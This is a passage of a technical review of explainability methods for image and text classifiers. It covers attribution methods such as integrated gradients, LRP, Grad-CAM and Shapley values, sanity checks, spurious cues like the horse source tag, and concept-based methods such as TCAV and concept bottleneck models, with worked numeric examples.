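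Integrated gradients can also change when Shapley values do not. Suppose we replace waiter × rude with waiter² × rude in the review classifier. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, every possible review keeps its score, so the Shapley values stay the same. But integrated gradients now give "rude" about −1.33 and "waiter" −0.67, because the path passes through fractional values, where the two formulas differ. No review contains half a word, so this seems a poor reason to change an explanation. Shapley values avoid fractional words, but for images they require other strange inputs, such as a photograph with half of its patches greyed out. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such inputs distort the results.

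### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), starts with the class score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its total, so LRP explains how the score built up inside this particular network. In the neural version of the review classifier, one neuron adds "waiter" and "rude", subtracts 1, and lowers the score by 1. If the two words divide that −1 between them, LRP gives the same result as Shapley values. If the subtracted 1 also counts as a contributor, it gets +1 and each word gets −1, the same score the words get under gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that LRP and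 gradient times input are equivalent in this second sense for a broad class of networks. Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, need special rules. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that their attention weights depend on the input, which stops the shares from adding up, so some versions of LRP treat those weights as constants. *HiLRP* (2026) extends such rules to more kinds of image transformer.

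### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that records where its pattern occurs and how strongly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer. They expect its detectors to respond to things like object parts, and its maps still keep the layout of the image, which later layers lose. The method has four steps:

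1. Choose a class c and find the slope of its score yᶜ with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ.
2. Average the slopes over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map: αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace negative totals with zero: Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ).
4. Stretch the result to the size of the image and lay it on top.

Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to fur, with activations 0, 4, 0, 2, and the other to dog collars, with activations 3, 0, 0, 1. For the class "wolf", their weights are 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is −3, 2, 0, 0, and setting negative values to zero gives the heatmap 0, 2, 0, 0. The collar in the first cell was strong evidence against "wolf", but the heatmap shows only a zero there. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because those areas probably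 belong to other classes, and because the maps locate objects less well when negative values are kept.

Grad-CAM shows where the patterns that push a class's score up are. It doesn't divide up the score, so its values don't sum to anything in particular. Its map is also coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Stretching the map produces the smooth blobs in the finished picture. The review classifier has no convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM can't explain it.

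### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both depend on the baseline, which the user chooses. For the burger review, both methods give these results:

| Baseline | Its score | tasty | rude | waiter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty review | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| "waiter" | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| "rude" | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| "rude waiter" | −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

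Someone who assumes every restaurant review mentions a waiter might choose the second row, where "rude" gets the whole penalty. All the rows are correct, but each explains the score relative to a different starting point. Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should always report which starting point they used.

For text, *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the empty string as a typical baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image. The baseline should have a score near zero, but that isn't sufficient, since a photograph of a microscope with a little adversarial noise can have a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the heatmap might partly explain the noise. With a black baseline, any black pixel in the input gets an attribution score of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If a classifier recognises huskies by their black noses, the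 heatmap will therefore leave the noses blank. Alternatives include a blurred copy of the image and an average over many baselines drawn from the training data.

The user also chooses which output to explain. If it is the probability of a favourable review instead of the score s, the Shapley values for "tasty", "rude" and "waiter" are about 0.53, −0.23 and −0.07. They sum to 0.23, the rise in probability from 0.5 for the empty review to 0.73 for the full one.

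### What it means to remove a part

Most classifiers can't accept an input with a part missing, so something has to replace that part. The simplest approach for images is to cover one region at a time, often with a grey square, and measure how far the score falls, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). LIME instead fills a missing region with the average of nearby pixels. For text, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) replaces the numbers that represent a word with zeros.

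Another option is to fill the gap with typical values from a dataset, but the two ways of doing this can give very different results. Suppose "burgers" and "tasty" always appear together, in half of all reviews, and consider only the 3 points that the classifier adds for "tasty", which average 1.5 across all reviews.

- The *interventional* method fills in missing words without regard to the words that are present. Adding "tasty" raises the average from 1.5 to 3 and adding "burgers" changes nothing, so the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.
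- The *conditional* method fills in missing words to match the ones that are present. Either word now implies the other and raises the average to 3, so the two share the credit and get 0.75 each.

Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running dispute between supporters of the two methods. Critics of the conditional method say it confuses association with causation, while critics of the interventional method say it tests the classifier on combinations that never occur, such as "tasty" without "burgers" in this example. The interventional method looks better for explaining what the classifier computed, because the conditional one gives half the credit to a word the classifier doesn't use. But the interventional method's scores are only as meaningful as the classifier's responses to unnatural inputs.

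### Choosing the unit

A network usually receives each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so gradient methods first produce a score for every number. Arras and colleagues add up these scores to get one score per word. For images, the unit may be a pixel, a square patch, a superpixel (a group of neighbouring pixels that look alike) or a whole object. Larger units make Shapley values much faster to compute, since a photograph may have a million pixels but only 50 superpixels.

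The choice of units can also change the scores. For example, a classifier might subtract 3 from a review's score only if "would", "not" and "return" all appear. Scored separately, each word has a Shapley value of −1. If the user treats "would not" as a single unit, that unit and "return" each get −1.5. The score for "return" has gone from −1 to −1.5, although the classifier is the same. Some topic explanations instead add up the existing word scores, which would give "would not" −2 and leave "return" at −1.

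*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) argues that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a central design decision. Patches and superpixels can cut an object in two. MorphoSHAP instead finds connected light and dark shapes, including shapes nested inside others. It labels each shape by size, on an eight-step scale, and by geometry, such as "circle" or "elongated". It then estimates the shapes' Shapley values with KernelSHAP, filling absent shapes with grey. One line of an explanation might read "S6, elongated, +0.41", where S6 means the shape covers 30 to 40 percent of the image.

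Prabhakaran and colleagues compared methods by restoring images piece by piece, starting with the most important pixels according to each explanation, and tracking the classifier's probability for its original class. On everyday photographs, the average probability was 0.88 with shapes and 0.74 with superpixels. On a set of bird pictures it was 0.89 with both, so the advantage of shapes depends on the images. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect shapes to work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture.

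Nested shapes complicate the scores because adding a large shape also adds everything inside it. If a classifier responds only to a bird's eye, whichever is added first, the eye or the whole bird, produces the full effect, and the other then adds nothing. Each shape therefore gets half the credit, even though the rest of the bird is irrelevant.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also say that their method describes the type of visual structure a classifier relies on, which overstates what it does. The explanation names shapes but is still syntactic, because the calculation only covers and uncovers regions and doesn't use the labels. A score of +0.41 for an elongated shape means that the region mattered, but perhaps because of its colour or texture rather than its elongation.

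### From scores to colours

The last step, drawing the scores, also involves choices. A colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three slopes, ignoring sign, so their heatmaps don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Sundararajan and colleagues combine the three scores and, in one set of medical images, show positive totals in green and negative ones in red.

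A chart can be unreadable even when its attribution scores are correct. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, tested standard SHAP and LIME charts in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, which are written from right to left. The plotting software reversed the letters and often broke the joins between them, but the attribution scores were unaffected. Text-recognition software had a character error rate between 82 and 98 percent on the word labels.

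## What a heatmap can and cannot establish

The best-known success of heatmaps concerns photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher-vector model, an older type of classifier that summarises small patches of an image statistically and takes a weighted sum of the results. The other was a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL photographs. The network was much better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1 percent against the Fisher-vector model's 60.0. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that show an object above those that don't.) On horses, though, the two were almost level, with the network at 81.6 percent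 and the Fisher-vector model at 80.5.

The researchers computed heatmaps for both models with LRP. The network's heatmaps covered the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's often concentrated on the lower left corner, where some photographs had a source tag with copyright information. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed although the benchmark had been widely used for years. When the researchers edited out the tag, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector model classified the car as a horse.

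The heatmap didn't show whether the model responded to the tag's letters, colour or sharp edges, but that didn't matter because none of these is a good reason to call something a horse. The tag was also well away from the animal, so a heatmap could separate the two, which it often can't do for a zebra's stripes and outline. Even so, the heatmap only suggested that the classifier depended on the tag, and establishing this required experiments that removed and added the tag.

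Neural networks can also rely on this cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues think their network avoided it because it had already learned from ImageNet what horses look like. But in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), the heatmaps of a network trained to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary ImageNet pictures highlighted the tags. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports that another network also relied on the tags in the same dataset.

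### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

A heatmap can't show what a network has learned if it would look the same for a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps change when a network's weights are replaced with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output of Inception v3, an image classifier, and worked back toward the input in 17 steps until no learned weights remained. They also randomized the weights of smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

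Randomizing the network's weights step by step substantially changed gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM, as it should. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. This method computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, which produces crisp and attractive pictures. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible through many steps. A viewer who ignored the signs might not have noticed that the weights had been randomized.

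In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it would for a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient times input gives the black background of a digit a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape shows through even if the gradient is pure noise. Guided backpropagation behaves more like an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues found that the outputs of these two methods look strikingly similar. Edges often coincide with the object that a viewer expects the classifier to use, so even an edge detector's output can look like an explanation of the classifier.

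In the first of two main replies, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute the original result to the choice of images. If a digit is the only thing in an image, a heatmap of a random network may well highlight it, and so will a correct heatmap of a trained one. They therefore built tasks in which the two heatmaps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one, so its heatmaps do depend on the network in some tasks. However, the evidence is largely a set of example heatmaps for readers to compare by eye, a practice the original study warned against.

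Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the test itself. Several of them helped to invent LRP, which does poorly on it. They make three points:

- The test rewards noise. They prove that a standard measure of similarity between images is lowest, on average, when two heatmaps are uncorrelated. A method that printed random dots would get an excellent score, and gradient heatmaps are noisy.
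- Scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers ignore a patch of grass, nothing above them can respond to it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after.
- Guided backpropagation and LRP beat the gradient methods in tests that cover parts of the image and measure the effect on the classifier's output.

The point about lower layers can't explain why guided backpropagation heatmaps stayed the same when every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld's argument might explain it, since most of the original pictures had one central object. But many of the photographs whose classifications people want explained also have one central object, and a guided backpropagation heatmap of such a photograph gives little indication of whether the network has learned anything.

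Researchers now mostly treat the test as a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, use it alongside other tests and acknowledge the problems that Binder and colleagues raised. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies it to a new method whose heatmaps look like edge drawings. After all the weights were randomised, the new heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.28 with the originals across 100 photographs, and the regions they selected overlapped by about 4 percent. An edge-like appearance therefore doesn't prove that a method ignores the network, though low similarity alone doesn't prove that a heatmap is informative.

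The early results also came from a narrow range of networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers. Attention rollout, a method for transformers that combines the attention weights of successive layers, gave very stable heatmaps that located objects poorly. Its formula doesn't include a class score, so it produces the same heatmap for "wolf" as for "husky" and can't explain why the classifier chose one over the other.

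### What the scores imply about changes

A high positive score does not establish that more of a feature would raise the class score further, though people often read it that way. Consider three networks with a single input, x, that all output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the actual input, x = 2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete, meaning that the input scores add up to the difference between those two outputs. Both methods therefore give x a score of 1 in all three networks, even if the networks respond differently when x rises above 2.

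| How the output changes from x = 0 to x = 2 | Score for x | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| rises steadily to 1 | 1 | output rises |
| rises to 1 halfway, then stays there | 1 | no change |
| rises to 2 halfway, then falls to 1 | 1 | output falls |

This assumes that each network continues in the same direction just beyond x = 2. The attribution score is correct in every row, but we can't use it to tell the three networks apart.

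Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, under two assumptions, no rule for inferring a classifier's behavior from attribution scores alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The behavior in question is how the classifier responds to changes in a feature near a given input. The first assumption is that the attribution method is complete and linear, so that it can score a sum term by term, as Shapley values do. The second is that the classifier could be any function in a fairly rich family, which neural networks easily provide.

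The theorem rules out only a guarantee. For any rule it covers, the family contains networks that defeat the rule, but the theorem doesn't show that networks trained on real data are usually among them. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. In the table, the gradient would be 0.5, 0 and −1. These values correctly describe the effect of a tiny change but can mislead about large changes, as the middle row shows.

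Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly, then running the classifier on inputs changed to answer it. The researchers in the horse study did this when they removed the tag. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for someone who has only a printed heatmap, but a much smaller one for a developer who can rerun the classifier.

### The objection to Shapley values from logic

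*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an explanation differently, as a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the values of the others, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no such set. For the burger review, "tasty" alone guarantees a favourable verdict, so "rude" and "waiter" are irrelevant, even though their Shapley values are −1.5 and −0.5.

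That conflict comes from explaining the score instead of the decision. If the output is 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable, "tasty" receives all the attribution. But Huang and Marques-Silva still find conflicts in classifiers that only output 0 or 1. One of their examples has the same logic as a lender that approves only applicants who have a job and exactly two of three credit cards. It refuses someone with a job and all three cards. Having all three cards guarantees refusal with or without a job, so the job is irrelevant.

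The Shapley values, with missing features averaged over every combination, are about 0.17 for the job and −0.12 for each card. Ranking the features by the size of these values puts the job first, even though it is irrelevant. Using an applicant with no job and no cards as the baseline widens the gap, with 0.25 for the job and −0.08 for each card. In another of their examples, a feature that belongs to a guaranteeing set has a Shapley value of exactly zero, while an irrelevant one has a value of 0.08.

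Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for any number of features above two or three, and they conclude that Shapley values are an unsuitable foundation for explanations. Their proof doesn't show how often trained classifiers behave like this. The Shapley values for the lender are also defensible. The job's positive sign is correct, because having a job gets anyone with exactly two cards approved. A refused applicant who reads the signs would correctly blame the cards, but one who assumes that the largest number identifies the reason for the refusal would blame the job. The case with a score of zero is harder to defend, because the sign doesn't help there. Calling this a refutation of Shapley values in general seems too strong, but they clearly can't be used to decide which features a verdict depended on.

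### Cues that nobody suspects

The neural network in the horse study also relied on a spurious cue. It only accepted square images, so software filled out the photographs by repeating their border pixels. For pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to treat it as evidence for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the cue. They found it only after clustering the heatmaps with SpRAy, which showed that the network had several distinct ways of recognising aeroplanes. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

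SpRAy shrinks each heatmap to a small grid, links it to its most similar neighbours and looks for separate groups. It found four groups among the Fisher-vector model's heatmaps for horses: one for horses with riders, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, one for tags in upright photographs and one for tags in wide photographs. A person still has to work out what the members of each group have in common.

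Clustering also helps find rare cues. If a fifth of horse pictures have a tag, ten randomly chosen heatmaps have an 89 percent chance of including at least one with the tag. For a cue in one picture out of a hundred, the chance is about 10 percent. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) correctly states that a single test image can expose the tag, but that image must contain the tag.

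Some cues, such as blur or a slight colour cast, have no location of their own. If a classifier relies on one, the heatmap may cover the object or the whole scene and look normal. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers to rely on planted cues, then checked whether someone who didn't know the cue could detect it from the explanations. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the classifier did not use.

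A reassuring heatmap can also be incomplete. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by a team at Oregon State University, reports that many images contain several different regions that are each enough for a classifier to make a confident prediction. A method that looks for only one such region might find the horse and miss the tag, even though the tag would also have been enough. The team instead draws a graph of several such regions that shows how the classifier's confidence changes when parts of them are missing. Users understood the classifier better with these graphs than with ordinary heatmaps, but the graphs took longer to read.

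### How readers supply the meaning

A heatmap that covers a dog's face does not establish that the classifier recognised the face, though most people conclude that it did. *Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. One heatmap explains why a photograph of a dog might show a Siberian husky, and it highlights the snout and a paw. A second heatmap explains why the same photograph might show a transverse flute, and it looks almost identical. Viewers find the husky heatmap convincing because they already know what a husky's face looks like, and that knowledge doesn't come from the heatmap.

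This problem affects tabular data less, because a column such as "systolic blood pressure" has a clear meaning by itself. But Cinà and colleagues observe that it returns when the meaning lies in a pattern across several columns, such as two blood measurements that together indicate kidney damage.

The Oregon State team found in many of its user studies that simple heatmaps increased people's trust without improving their predictions of the network's output, and sometimes made those predictions worse. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would rather have experts verify a system's predictions than explain them afterwards. Cinà and colleagues propose something less drastic, which is to turn the viewer's interpretation into a hypothesis and test it. Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via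 semantic match*, give the procedure:

1. Choose a reference heatmap and state what it seems to show, for example "the classifier is using the dog's tail".
2. Decide how to measure the distance between two heatmaps, and how close they must be to count as similar.
3. Find all the images whose heatmaps are similar to the reference.
4. Find all the images that fit the hypothesis, in this case those with a visible tail.
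5. Measure how far the two groups overlap.

Suppose 100 images have similar heatmaps, 200 show a tail, and 80 are in both groups. The precision is 80/100 = 0.8, so a heatmap like this usually comes from an image with a tail. The recall is 80/200 = 0.4, so most images with tails produce some other heatmap. The interpretation is partly right, but "the classifier uses tails" would overstate it. Since both figures depend on the cut-off for similarity, Cinà and colleagues also calculate the AUC, which summarises performance over all cut-offs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that images that fit the hypothesis are perfectly separated from those that don't.

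They first tried this on artificial data with three features, where the third reversed the effect of the first. A classifier learned the task perfectly, so it must have learned the reversal. The hypothesis that the explanations reflected this reversal had an AUC of 0.99, but explanations that should have been alike were often far apart, with a median distance of 0.20. The second feature, which the hypothesis didn't mention, added irrelevant variation. Leaving it out of the distance reduced the median to 0.09, while the AUC fell to 0.92. The change was sensible, but the researchers made it after seeing the first result. Someone who kept adjusting the distance until the hypothesis passed would reintroduce confirmation bias.

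Their second experiment used pictures of coloured rectangles. A neural network classified the red one as big or small compared with the others, and it was right 91.5 percent of the time. For many pictures, less than 5 percent of the total attribution fell on the red rectangle. The red, largest and smallest rectangles together usually received less than half. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network was probably using a spurious cue.

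That conclusion is possible but not well supported. A small rectangle with 5 percent of the attribution may still have more attribution per pixel than the background. The network also can't identify the largest rectangle without comparing it with the others, so we should expect some attribution to them. The high AUC values add little support. The hypotheses concerned the share of attribution on certain rectangles, and the distance between heatmaps was the difference in that share, so a good match largely followed from the choice of measure. Changing the background while keeping the rectangles the same would be a more direct test.

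The procedure works best when the hypothesis, such as "this photograph has a source tag", describes the image independently of the heatmap. Even then, it needs images that distinguish the hypothesis from alternatives. If every dog with a visible tail also has visible hind legs, "tail" and "hind legs" will match the heatmaps equally well. If the heatmaps are unfaithful, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge, even a perfect match gives no information about the classifier.

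## Explanations in terms of named concepts

When a heatmap covers a zebra's body, viewers have to decide whether the stripes or the outline mattered. In concept methods, someone first names a property, such as stripes, and a calculation then estimates how much the classifier depends on it.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a widely used method called TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors. It treats a layer's activations for one picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and it assumes that a concept such as "striped" corresponds to a direction in that space. The method has six steps:

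1. Collect pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. Thirty of the first kind are sometimes enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, known as a probe, that separates the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the concept's side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, v.
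5. For each picture x of the class in question, measure how fast the class score rises as the activations move along v.
6. Count how often it rises.

In symbols, the fifth and sixth steps are

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

TCAV = (pictures of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all pictures of the class)

where a stands for the activations of x, h turns them into the class score, and ∇h lists the slopes of h, one per activation.

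Suppose the layer has two neurons. Two striped pictures have activations (5, 4) and (2, 8), and two random pictures have (1, 1) and (1, 0). The line that separates them with the widest gap is 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 3.9, so v = (0.8, 0.6). Four zebra photographs then give these results:

| Photograph | Slopes of the "zebra" score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| B | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
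| D | (1, −2) | −0.4 |

The score rises in three photographs out of four, so TCAV is 0.75. An irrelevant concept should get about 0.5. TCAV uses only the signs of the values, so it measures how consistently a concept raises the class score, but not by how much. The result would still be 0.75 if the first three values were 0.001.

The method uses directions because a concept may involve many neurons at once. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* found some support for this. Keeping only the activations most associated with a concept raised the probability of the correct class by 0.19 on average, while boosting the single most relevant neuron had almost no effect. The concepts in that test were the classes themselves, so the result is weaker evidence about properties such as "striped".

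### What TCAV adds to a heatmap

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a setting where they could check its answers. They wrote captions such as "cab" on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. TCAV scores for "caption" and for the pictured object closely matched the results. They also showed heatmaps from the same networks to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were. People answered correctly 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

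This failure is striking because the caption and the object were in different places, so a heatmap could in principle have separated them. But the test covered only two heatmap methods, and nobody asked the participants to interpret TCAV scores.

The advantage should be larger when two properties occupy the same part of an image. For "zebra", "striped" had a higher TCAV score than the other textures tested. In a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease also raised the score for mild disease. This was consistent with the classifier's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the result said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

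TCAV still doesn't establish that stripes contributed to any particular zebra's score. Like the gradient of a pixel, S(x) describes the effect of a tiny change. In TCAV the change is to the activations, and it might not correspond to any real picture.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model gives a more direct explanation of its decisions because it has to compute them from concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write its two stages as ĉ = g(x), which maps the image to concept scores, and ŷ = f(ĉ), which maps those scores alone to the class.

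Suppose the second stage is a weighted sum, and the score for "crow" is 2 × "black wings" + 3 × "thick beak". If the model predicts 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.2 for "thick beak", they contribute 1.8 and 0.6 to a total of 2.4. A birdwatcher who can see that the beak is thick can change the 0.2 to 1, which raises the total to 4.8. So users can see how much each concept contributed to the score and correct the concepts that the model got wrong.

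Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages. In *independent* training, the second stage learns from the true concepts. In *sequential* training, it learns from the first stage's predictions. In *joint* training, both stages learn together to reduce a weighted sum of class and concept errors. They used knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes.

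On the X-rays, the joint model's typical error in grading arthritis was 0.418, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. Replacing two predicted concepts with a radiologist's readings cut the error to about 0.3. On the birds, the joint model was right 80.1 percent of the time and the ordinary network 82.5 percent. When the researchers gave each species a new kind of background after training, the joint model was wrong 48 percent of the time and the ordinary network 63 percent.

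Koh and colleagues also fitted probes to the ordinary bird network. These got 9 percent of the attributes wrong, compared with 3 percent for the bottleneck, which suggests that a network may not represent people's concepts neatly unless someone trains it to. The drawback of a bottleneck is that it explains only its own predictions, so a hospital that wants this kind of explanation would have to replace the classifier it already uses.

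Labelling 112 attributes by hand is also expensive. "Label-free" bottlenecks avoid this by taking their concepts from a language model and scoring them with an image-text model such as CLIP, which rates how well a phrase matches a picture. Some versions also show where each concept is in the picture. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that label-free bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. They also need concepts that can be put into words and an image-text model that can recognise them, which is a serious restriction in specialised fields.

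### Language-anchored decomposition

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, use the same two sources of language but leave the original classifier unchanged. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" for "cat". It may not use the class name, and a filter removes near-duplicates.
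2. A program draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on the image, one point at a time. CLIP rates how well each marked copy matches "a photo of pointy ears" and the other phrases. The ratings form a table S, with a row for each location and a column for each concept.
3. The classifier's activations at the same locations form a second table, A. The method keeps S fixed and finds the non-negative table W that minimises ½‖A − SWᵀ‖². W gives each concept its own pattern of activations.
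4. For a new picture, the method keeps W fixed and finds the concept scores that best rebuild the classifier's activations. CLIP plays no part in this step.

Suppose the third step gives "pointy ears" the pattern (2, 1) and "whiskers" the pattern (0, 3). If the classifier's activations at some location are (4, 5), the scores there are 2 for "pointy ears" and 1 for "whiskers", because 2 × (2, 1) + 1 × (0, 3) = (4, 5). Each concept's scores across all locations form a heatmap.

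The method also reports each concept's share of the rebuilt activations. In the example, the shares are about 60 percent for "pointy ears" and 40 percent for "whiskers". These are not shares of the class score. If the "cat" score were the second activation, 5, "pointy ears" would contribute 2 and "whiskers" 3, which reverses the order. A concept's contribution to the class score is the measure of how much it mattered to the classification.

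Akash and colleagues ran two main tests. Insertion measures how well the top concepts restore the classifier's prediction, and deletion measures how much removing them damages it. Higher scores are better on both.

| Classifier | Insertion | Deletion | Best rival's deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyday objects | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.939 |
| scenes | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.919 |
| eye disease | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.863 |
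| skin lesions | 0.980 | 0.418 | 0.366 |
| everyday objects, transformer | 0.98 | 0.02 | none tested |

The rival methods find patterns of activations without naming them, so this method adds names with little or no loss in performance on most of these tests. It did poorly on skin lesions because its concepts mostly covered the lesion's border, while the classifier evidently also relied on the interior. The transformer's 0.02 isn't comparable with the other figures, because the transformer predicts from a separate set of activations that the test left intact. But its concept maps were also poor, and for one elephant the "large ears" map covered the whole head.

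When the researchers let the method learn S instead of taking it from CLIP, the deletion score for everyday objects fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language does more than label the results. The drop shows that CLIP's ratings help to find patterns the classifier depends on, but not that the names are right, because swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "whiskers" at the end would leave every test score the same. A better control would start from a list of deliberately wrong phrases.

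### Reasons missing from the vocabulary

None of these methods can identify a concept that nobody supplied. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow in the image, TCAV scores for "fur" and "pointed ears" won't reveal it. Language-anchored decomposition may even mislabel the missing concept. In the two-neuron example, a collar with activations (4, 2) would get a score of 2 for "pointy ears" and 0 for "whiskers". The fit would be perfect, so the user would see no sign of the mistake.

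A longer list of concepts helps. Increasing the vocabulary from 10 concepts per class to 100 raised the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.956, though few people would read an explanation with 100 parts. TCAV lets anyone who suspects that a new concept matters test it without retraining the classifier. An explanation can also include the share that its vocabulary fails to cover, such as the 46 percent residual in the decomposition of the topiary garden. These remedies reduce the problem, but a user still has to think of the missing concept, such as snow, or use a method that finds concepts without labels.

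### Unrepresentative examples and misleading probes

In TCAV, "striped" means whatever the example pictures have in common. Kim and colleagues made a direction from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because the executives wore suits.

Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject a concept unless its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check rejected "dotted" for the zebra class despite its high score. But only the random pictures change between runs, while the concept examples stay the same. If every "striped" example shows an animal on grass, all 500 runs may find the same mixture of stripes and grass, and the concept will pass.

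High accuracy doesn't rule this out either, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes*. They trained a probe to detect horses, for example, in the activations of an image classifier. They then collected pictures without horses that the probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to recognise those. Across 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81 percent of the time. The second probes, which had seen no examples of the concept, were right 74 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

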